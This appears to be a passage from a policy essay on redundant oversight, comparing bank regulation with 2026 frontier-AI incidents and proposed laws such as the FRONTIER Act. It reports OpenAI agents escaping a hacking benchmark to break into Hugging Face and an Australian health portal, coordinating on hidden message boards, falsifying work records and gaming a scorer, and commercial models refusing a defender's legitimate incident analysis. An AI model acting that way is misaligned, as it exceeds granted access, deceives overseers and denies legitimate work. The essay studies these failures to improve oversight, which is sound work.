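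Higher compliance costs were in turn associated with a greater chance of a contract ending early. The results held after the researchers controlled for political and economic factors. Reforms that reduced the number of jurisdictions or centralized lawmaking weakened the effects.

These results are a good reason to take the burden of overlapping oversight seriously, but they don't show that the extra agencies were a mistake, because the study measured the burden on contractors and not the errors that agencies caught. Some contracts may have ended early because paperwork led contractors to give up on worthwhile projects, and others because an agency found a real problem.

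A study that measured errors would need to estimate the dangers that every overseer missed. One way, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals, is to have two overseers work separately and compare their lists. If the first finds a problems, the second finds b, and c problems are on both lists, then

total number of problems ≈ ab / c

Suppose two bank examiners find 40 and 30 problems, with 20 in common. Multiplying 40 by 30 and dividing by 20 gives an estimated total of 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that the examiners' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same hard problems, the real number remaining is higher. Nobody could have compared such lists for Washington Mutual's home loans in 2007, because the Office of Thrift Supervision kept the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation away from the files.

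### Why cases can't settle the matter

Governments investigate disasters much more thoroughly than near misses. When Washington Mutual failed, American law required an inspector general to review any bank failure that cost the insurance fund at least $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. Washington Mutual's failure cost the fund nothing, but the inspectors general reviewed it anyway because of the bank's size. If an FDIC examiner had quietly persuaded another bank to stop making reckless loans in 2004, the law would not have required a report, and the bank would look as if it had never been in danger.

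Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is one of the few regulatory catches to become famous, and it did so because other countries sold the drug. If every country had waited for better data, no one would have seen the harm it could do, and Kelsey might be known, if at all, as an official who kept a sedative from patients.

Extra oversight can also look harmful because regulators may give more attention to the firms that worry them most. Suppose a government assigns a second examiner to 100 risky banks, eight of which would otherwise fail, and the examiner prevents half of those failures. Another 100 safe banks have one examiner, and one of them fails. The banks with two examiners fail four times as often as the others, even though the second examiner halved their failures. The FDIC created a similar pattern in 2002, when it assigned full-time examiners to the eight largest insured institutions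 because their failure would do the most damage.

Companies also sometimes choose their regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a federal inquiry, concluded that AIG had deliberately chosen the OTS because it was a weak regulator (Insurance Journal, 2011). If reckless companies seek out lenient overseers, researchers can't tell from the failures alone how much harm the leniency did. Congress adds to the problem when its committees create agencies for their own reasons, as Doran describes, because the number of overseers may then reflect an industry's politics more than its dangers.

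Better evidence would come from changes in oversight that are unrelated to how risky a firm is. A government could choose at random which of a group of similar banks get a second examiner, then compare the problems found and the time spent on compliance at banks with and without one. It would need many banks, because failures are rare, and it would have to keep the second examiner's findings even when they led to no further action.

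## What have the overlapping overseers of frontier AI caught and missed?

Frontier AI's overseers have a short record, and most of the incidents that companies and governments have documented in detail date from 2026. In two of them, OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers. The documents show who noticed, on what evidence, and whether they could do anything about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

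In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the models would show their full ability. Agents escaped from these tests and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses AI to sort through its security alerts, and it detected the attack when several of them fitted together. It shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and published an account on July 16. It needed no one's permission because it owned the machines, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

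OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's own monitors flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies then compared findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had come across one of OpenAI's internal systems in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly named its models on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

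Hugging Face was guarding its own servers and had no duty to oversee OpenAI, so its role resembles the overlap that Landau admired. Its monitoring used different records and staff from OpenAI's, so it could catch what OpenAI's had missed. But it caught the agents only after they had broken in. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days, and a less watchful victim might not have noticed them at all.

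The investigation also ran into a weakness shared by commercial frontier models. Hugging Face first tried using them to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company that subscribes to three commercial models, two of them as backups, may find in an emergency that all three refuse the same job.

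### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe at least three times that the company's staff saw signs of trouble before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
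| June 27 | A monitor flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a security test who were passing messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7 |

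Another monitor would probably have given OpenAI one more warning of the same kind. The company had already detected the behavior more than six weeks before the attack, but the process failed at later steps. What one team saw in May did not reach the people in charge in July. The responders in June also saw the message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not understand that agents were cooperating.

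California's lawsuit leaves open whether OpenAI ignored such signs or missed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that it did some of each. OpenAI's report itself suggests that staff saw the behavior but misjudged what it meant. An extra reviewer who knew about all three warnings could have helped, but one who saw only the June alert might well have given the same advice as the on-call staff.

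Letting the test continue after the June alert was an understandable mistake if the alert was one of hundreds. Models often try shortcuts in training, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Still, pausing a test is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product from its users. OpenAI paused these tests for about two days in July with no great harm to anyone, so it could have tolerated many false alarms.

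OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI had a suitable second layer of protection but was not using it where its least restrained models were running.

The company's conclusion is close to Landau's. It wants "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security goal, reasoning that agents would then have to get around all of them at once. Such controls would make an escape harder, but they would not by themselves have changed the advice of June 27.

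### What each investigation could see

On August 26 OpenAI published its 37-page report, and outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote the longer report together.

The OpenAI and METR reports cover rather different ground. OpenAI described events from May onward, including the warnings, its staff's response, an attack by the agents on its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is almost entirely about what the agents did and thought between July 7 and July 13. It addressed seven questions agreed with OpenAI, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement did not cover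 whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would be enough. According to the METR report, the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

The two reports therefore provide a second look at the agents, but not at the staff who were supposed to be watching them. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of why staff let the tests go on.

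The outside team had unusually good access to information about the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked in depth with nine of its researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which the company had made inaccessible.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what this selection might miss, OpenAI added 1,196 records, some of which were already in the first set, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators revised their report substantially as a result. They also took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that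 their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is sensible because it tests one set of data against another, although both sets came from OpenAI.

METR and Redwood's second look at the attack produced a new conclusion about the agents' motive. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were after the benchmark's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's summary likewise calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, though it also describes the agents' interest in how the test was scored. METR and Redwood concluded that this interest was the main motive. Most of the agents concerned could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. The difference matters in practice because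 a developer who believed the agents wanted answers might just hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents who already had them.

The terms of the investigation limited its independence. METR's policy is to take no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the engagement. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text. It also says that concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents affected some of its judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its findings. Any evaluator who works by invitation must feel this pressure.

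A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, has. METR has called for broader inquiries that would trace misbehavior to a model's training and judge the developer's remedies. It accepts that such inquiries could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

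### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an Australian government website refused some data to an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. The agent went into an older portal anyway and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The government believes the agent took no personal data.

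Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the entry into the portal to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's monitoring and the portal's own security both missed it for 53 days, until OpenAI found it on August 11 while reviewing what its models had been doing in training.

OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. On September 10 it emailed a general address that researchers use to report security flaws, which staff check once a day. Nobody saw the message until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman in person about a week before the government formally learned of the breach.

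Two organizations could have caught the intrusion, but neither did at first. When one of them eventually found it, the other didn't learn of it for a month. Australia's officials could not protect the portal because they did not know an agent had entered it, and they had little power over OpenAI afterwards. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

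More encouragingly, OpenAI used what it had learned from the July attack to search old training and test records for similar behavior. It probably found the Medicare intrusion this way, in which case Hugging Face's discovery led indirectly to a second one. The attack also prompted at least one competitor to search its records. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

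OpenAI's reporting improved too. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the same hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way during a test. He said this allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper entry within 48 hours.

### What California learned from OpenAI

The largest count of loss-of-control incidents in the public record came from a state government. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents by the time California sued on November 16.

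If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the events. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the higher figure also exceeds the number outside researchers had discovered. But "incident" is a broad term, so the 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks by OpenAI's agents, and many of the undisclosed ones may have been minor.

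California has subpoena power, which METR lacks, but its subpoenas got it little more than a rough count of incidents. The complaint says that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR's subject was narrower, but it received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work and learned in depth what happened in one of the incidents. OpenAI told NPR that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

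One incident in the complaint happened on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped from its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that account is right, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting trouble since the summer, but its monitoring system still wasn't authorized to intervene.

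### Second looks by a competitor and by governments

The examples so far mostly involve harm that had already happened. Some second looks in 2025 found problems in calmer conditions.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than it had expected to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. Its test of GPT-4.1 also filled a gap left by OpenAI, which had released the model in April without a separate safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

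When OpenAI evaluated Anthropic's models, it found that they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them but got more wrong. The comparison showed that neither company was simply better and that each had settled on a different balance between refusing to answer and answering wrongly.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, and found some in nearly every model from both companies. OpenAI already knew about the problem because it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April after users complained. Before that release, some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company's formal tests had not measured sycophancy, a trial with users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update. A second overseer with a proper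 test for sycophancy might have produced a result that managers would find harder to dismiss than the testers' impression.

The exchange had limits. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, each company switched off some of the other's outer safeguards, and the models were already on sale. Neither company could make the other fix anything. A competitor also gains from finding faults, but may go easy on its rival in the hope of similar treatment.

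Government testers have also found weaknesses. In 2025 the US testing center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In both cases OpenAI had already built and tested the defenses itself, so these are fairly clear successes for redundancy. They were also easy, because OpenAI had asked for the help and could make the repairs without giving up a product.

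The UK institute's testing in 2026 has also helped explain the July attack. METR notes that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too, and cites an incident report from the institute's tests of hacking ability. This makes it less likely that the behavior comes from something specific to OpenAI's training, and means other developers had reason to look for it in their own tests.

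### The same records and the same analyst

Hugging Face had its own record of the July attack, but METR and Redwood relied on records from OpenAI. That reliance matters because the agents had tried to falsify the records of their work, thinking that the scorer would read them. More than 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained false entries, all of which were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no sign of a better-concealed change but could not rule one out.

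If agents get better at falsifying records, one false record could mislead every overseer who relies on the developer's files. A separate record, such as Hugging Face's log of about 17,600 actions, would then be more useful than having another overseer read OpenAI's records.

METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis because people could not have read so much material in six days. According to Greenblatt, the same model had accounted for roughly 5% of the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the analysis, suggested that the first had made the behavior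 sound too worrying.

Research on AI judges gives reason to fear this, since they favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. The team noticed no outright lies but was not confident it would have caught them. It checked samples by hand where it could. Giving part of the work to another company's model would have been a useful further check, although models from different companies also share many errors.

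### Flawed benchmarks

A flaw in the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to the attack. Its makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness that the agent had to use could not give it what the task demanded. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept going and looked for another way.

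An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, so on OpenAI's evidence 22% is an upper limit on the share of faulty tasks. But ExploitGym is public, so every developer or evaluator who uses it gets the same broken tasks, and their results will understate what models can do. OpenAI's 2026 audits also found flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used tests of programming ability. If three evaluators report similar scores on the same benchmark, their agreement may only reflect their use of the same test.

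A flaw of this kind can be repaired once someone finds it. Sharing a benchmark also means that more people examine it and that scores from different testers are easier to compare. The risk is greatest when every overseer uses the benchmark for the same decision and none has its own tests.

### The same outside firm

Developers often hire specialists to run dangerous tests, and several may hire the same one. Meta and Google have both had incidents in tests run with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. OpenAI seems to have had some too, since Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company described incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

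Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. It is unclear whether Irregular was involved in those tests, so they should not count as evidence against the firm. Even in the other cases, an incident during a joint test does not show who made the mistake, because the developer may have supplied the faulty settings.

The concern remains reasonable even without a finding of blame. If one contractor builds test environments for four developers and makes the same mistake in each, four seemingly separate companies can have the same accident. Incidents involving the UK institute raise a related problem, because an outside evaluator needs somewhere to run a dangerous model, and that gives the model another place to escape from.

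### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it can pass every overseer's tests. The ability to recognize a test could therefore be a common cause of misses by safety teams, nonprofits and government institutes.

Models sometimes recognize tests. When Anthropic and outside evaluators tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, in 2025, it wrote several times that it thought it was being tested. This makes its good behavior in those tests harder to interpret, though it doesn't by itself prove that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test.

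The agents in July knew they were being tested and still behaved badly. They had read about the benchmark and spent days reasoning about how the scorer would judge them, a kind of reasoning OpenAI calls metagaming. Knowing about the test made their misbehavior worse. The misbehavior also achieved nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to defeat. So overseers can't assume a model that recognizes a test will always look safer than it is. It may also do things in the test that it would have no reason to do elsewhere, which would cause false alarms.

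Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but if they all copy the same scenario, models may learn to recognize that one too. Records of what models do in ordinary use are less prone to this problem because there is no test to recognize. A review of training records, rather than a test designed to catch it, uncovered the Medicare intrusion, but only after it was over.

### The cases compared

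| Case | Who noticed first, and how | Who could act | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, from its own security alerts | Hugging Face on its servers; OpenAI on the agents | Redundancy, though only after the break-in |
| OpenAI's warnings, May to July 2026 | OpenAI's staff and monitors | OpenAI, whose staff did not see what the signs meant | Detection without effective action |
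| The agents' motive | METR and Redwood, from OpenAI's records | OpenAI | Redundancy, within a narrow scope |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, 53 days later, from training records | OpenAI; Australia only once it knew | Two misses, then detection without a prompt warning |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI, which told California | OpenAI; California only by asking a court | Redundancy in finding out; little power to act |
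| Training run of September 20, 2026 (alleged) | OpenAI's monitor, within minutes | Human reviewers, two hours later | Detection without power to act |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's expert testers | OpenAI's managers | Detection without power to act |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange, 2025 | Each company, with its own tests | Only the company that made the model | Redundancy in detection; no power to act |
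| US and UK government tests, 2025 | The two governments' testers | OpenAI, which made repairs | Redundancy |
| Commercial models that refused Hugging Face's analysis | Hugging Face, when it tried them | Hugging Face, by using an open-weight model | Common cause |
| Impossible tasks in ExploitGym | OpenAI and METR, after the attack | The benchmark's makers and users | Common cause |
| Incidents in tests involving Irregular | Not clear in every case | The developers and the firm | Possible common cause |

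## Should overlapping AI rules and regulators be merged?

A frontier developer that operates in the United States and Europe already has safety duties under California and EU law, and will soon have more under New York and Illinois law. The Trump administration and much of the industry want Congress to replace the state laws with one national standard. Many state lawmakers and privacy groups want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, or to leave the states alone.

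As of December 2026 Congress has done none of these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made that objection to each federal attempt since (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

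The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and the bill's referral to two House committees. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill has not passed, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and she would have to reintroduce it.

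### What four laws require

| Law | What developers must report | Who examines it | Does an outsider test the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, critical incidents and risks from internal use | The state's emergency services office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law | Not required |
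| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | A safety framework and incidents | The state and an outside auditor | The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework |
| EU AI Act, enforceable on frontier models since August 2026 | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission may test the model itself |

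Ziosi notes that the state laws resemble each other partly because California's inspired the other two. This similarity makes them cheaper to comply with, but a gap in California's law may also appear in the others. The laws still differ, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's approach, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope can block legislation.

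Which incidents an overseer learns about depends on how the law defines them. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it as a loss of control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control.

The EU has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that whether an incident must be reported under EU law depends on how one reads a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's entry into the Australian health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

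### Second looks and second copies

Four offices that rely on the same incident reports from a developer will all miss an incident that the developer never noticed or decided it did not have to report.

Giving one investigator access to a company's records can catch more incidents than adding several agencies that rely on the company's reports. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer reports 70% of its serious incidents and an agency overlooks the importance of one report in five. With one agency, 44% of incidents get no proper attention, made up of the 30% that the developer didn't report and the 14% that the agency overlooked. Four agencies that err independently would reduce the total to 30.1%, but even a hundred could not get it below 30%, because none of them would see the unreported incidents. If an investigator with access to the company's records finds half of all incidents, reported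 or not, then one agency and one investigator together miss 22%.

Sending the same report to a second regulator still has some value, because that regulator may demand more proof, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. It also helps if the first regulator is short of staff or doesn't want to act. But a second regulator reading the same report adds much less than someone who collects new evidence.

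By that standard, the four laws now provide few second looks. The clearest example is the Commission's power to test a model, but it adds nothing until the Commission uses it. Illinois's auditors will see inside companies from 2028, but they may check only that a developer ran every test in its framework, not whether those were the right tests. British and American government testers examine models directly, but only by agreement. Merging the offices that receive reports would therefore do little to reduce the chance of detecting problems, but merging the bodies that run their own tests could reduce it a lot.

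### The case for one national regime

The industry's most quoted figure for the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

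Even if the figure is right, it covers the wrong laws for this purpose, because most state AI laws have nothing to do with frontier safety. The same analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Nathan Leamer of the industry-backed group Build American AI argues in Semafor's *Debatable* that a patchwork of laws makes compliance virtually impossible for startups, but the heaviest duties in frontier laws fall on companies with very large revenues or budgets, which can afford another filing.

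Conflicting duties would be a better reason to merge, because a company can't obey two contradictory orders however much it spends. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes an example that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, gave at a panel on December 1. Some laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do it. That conflict is real, but it comes from child-safety law. Where the frontier laws differ, a company can usually comply with all of them. For example, California generally allows 15 days to report a critical incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

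Scarce expertise is a stronger argument for merging. Few people can judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, and if four governments compete to hire them, each may end up with too few. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers for such tests. States can't easily replicate these resources. But the federal testing center would need far more money to use them well. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given it $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026), about ten times its reported budget.

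A single regime would also make responsibility clearer. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, Obernolte says he wants Washington to go first and "define where the lanes are". His concern is reasonable, because more than 150 supervisors of AIG left one dangerous business to a single weak supervisor. But rules can make clear whose job it is to test for a danger and still assign that job to more than one body.

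### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI has proposed the most detailed national regime of any company that would be subject to one. Its blueprint, published in June, describes a "reverse federalism" in which states try out frontier laws, Congress adopts what those laws have in common, and the federal law then overrides state laws about the same risks.

The plan would add several reviewers. Large developers would hire an outside auditor each year. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the federal center, now called CAISSI, before public release. Outside assessors certified by the center would periodically examine highly capable internal models and progress toward AI that improves itself. OpenAI wants developers to remain free to invite other testers, because it thinks evaluation needs several sources of expertise.

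This would greatly improve detection. It would add much less power to act, because the center could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to go ahead. If the center missed a deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Kelsey could stop the FDA's 60-day clock by asking for more data about thalidomide, but OpenAI's plan gives the center no such power. A government could end the evaluations without repealing the law by cutting the center's budget so much that the center missed every deadline. State regulators would be the natural backup, but the plan would remove their power to regulate the same risks. OpenAI benefits from this arrangement, though its proposal for mandatory evaluations goes further than any current American law.

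### The case for keeping several

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for spreading oversight beyond the executive branch. The essay borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering, where a well-designed system keeps working, though less well, after a part fails. Federal AI policy does badly by this standard. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted until the first week of the next administration, when a single decision to revoke it put everything that depended on it at risk.

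The essay suggests two remedies. The first is a law that protects AI workers who report dangers, even before anyone has broken a law or suffered harm. If the Labor Department didn't decide a worker's complaint within 180 days, the worker could take it to federal court. This would prevent a hostile department from stalling a case indefinitely, although the department could still issue a hasty decision before the deadline. The second is to give Congress and state attorneys general their own technical experts. Congress had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until it cut off the agency's funding in 1995.

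Recent events support the worry about relying on one department. CAISSI's position is already uncertain, and its parent, the Commerce Department, is under scrutiny over its enforcement of limits on chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. No one has established that they did, but if a law put all frontier oversight in his department, a conflict of interest there could compromise all of it.

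State lawmakers make a related argument about speed and experimentation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, calls states "laboratories of democracy" and says three years, the length of one proposed freeze on state laws, is "a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against that freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But Fiefia also told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is a large concession because frontier laws are about those risks.

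His own bill, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, shows another limit to the argument. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Separate states are less independent than they look, since one administration can press several of them at once. Some still resist pressure, as Connecticut's governor did in signing a broad AI law that the industry had asked to have vetoed.

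The essay acknowledges that spreading authority can slow a good administration as well as a bad one, and that some state experiments will be unwise. The case for several regulators is strongest where they can investigate and go to court separately, as California did in suing OpenAI, and weak where they all just collect the developer's own account.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

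The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to judgment.

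The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The process would run as follows:

1. The verifier reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier gives its opinion of those plans within seven days.
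4. The developer sends the department that opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the original report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any time, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The first and last steps clearly improve on today's arrangements. Warnings would reach someone with the power to act without having to pass through the developer's executives. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison.

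The main objection to such a power is the risk of false alarms. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes an earlier federal intervention that relied on improvised legal authority and gave the affected company no due process. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. The bill partly addresses these concerns. A developer could get a hearing and a decision within 30 days of applying, and the Secretary would have to justify the order. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for six weeks, about twice as long as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June.

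The bill also relies heavily on one official, the Secretary. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary ignored a verifier's warning, no other federal agency could restrict the model for that reason.

### Will the verifiers be independent?

A developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the department must revoke the license of any verifier that loses that independence. The department must also revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to put warnings in writing. But people harmed in a catastrophe could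 sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so losing the license would be the main penalty for carelessness.

Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, argues that competition between them will keep methods up to date. Even if it does, competition doesn't give any model a second verifier. It may also reward leniency, since a developer can choose the licensed verifier that is easiest to satisfy, much as AIG chose its regulator. The department could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This would be an independent check if a different verifier did it, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier.

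The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review the market every year, counting the licensed verifiers and reporting on their capacity, obstacles to new entrants and threats to their independence. The review could reveal, for example, that three large developers all depend on the same verifier. It would not measure how many dangers verifiers miss, because the bill doesn't require the office to test them. Testing whether verifiers find deliberately hidden flaws would provide better evidence of what they miss than counting firms.

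### What would happen to state law

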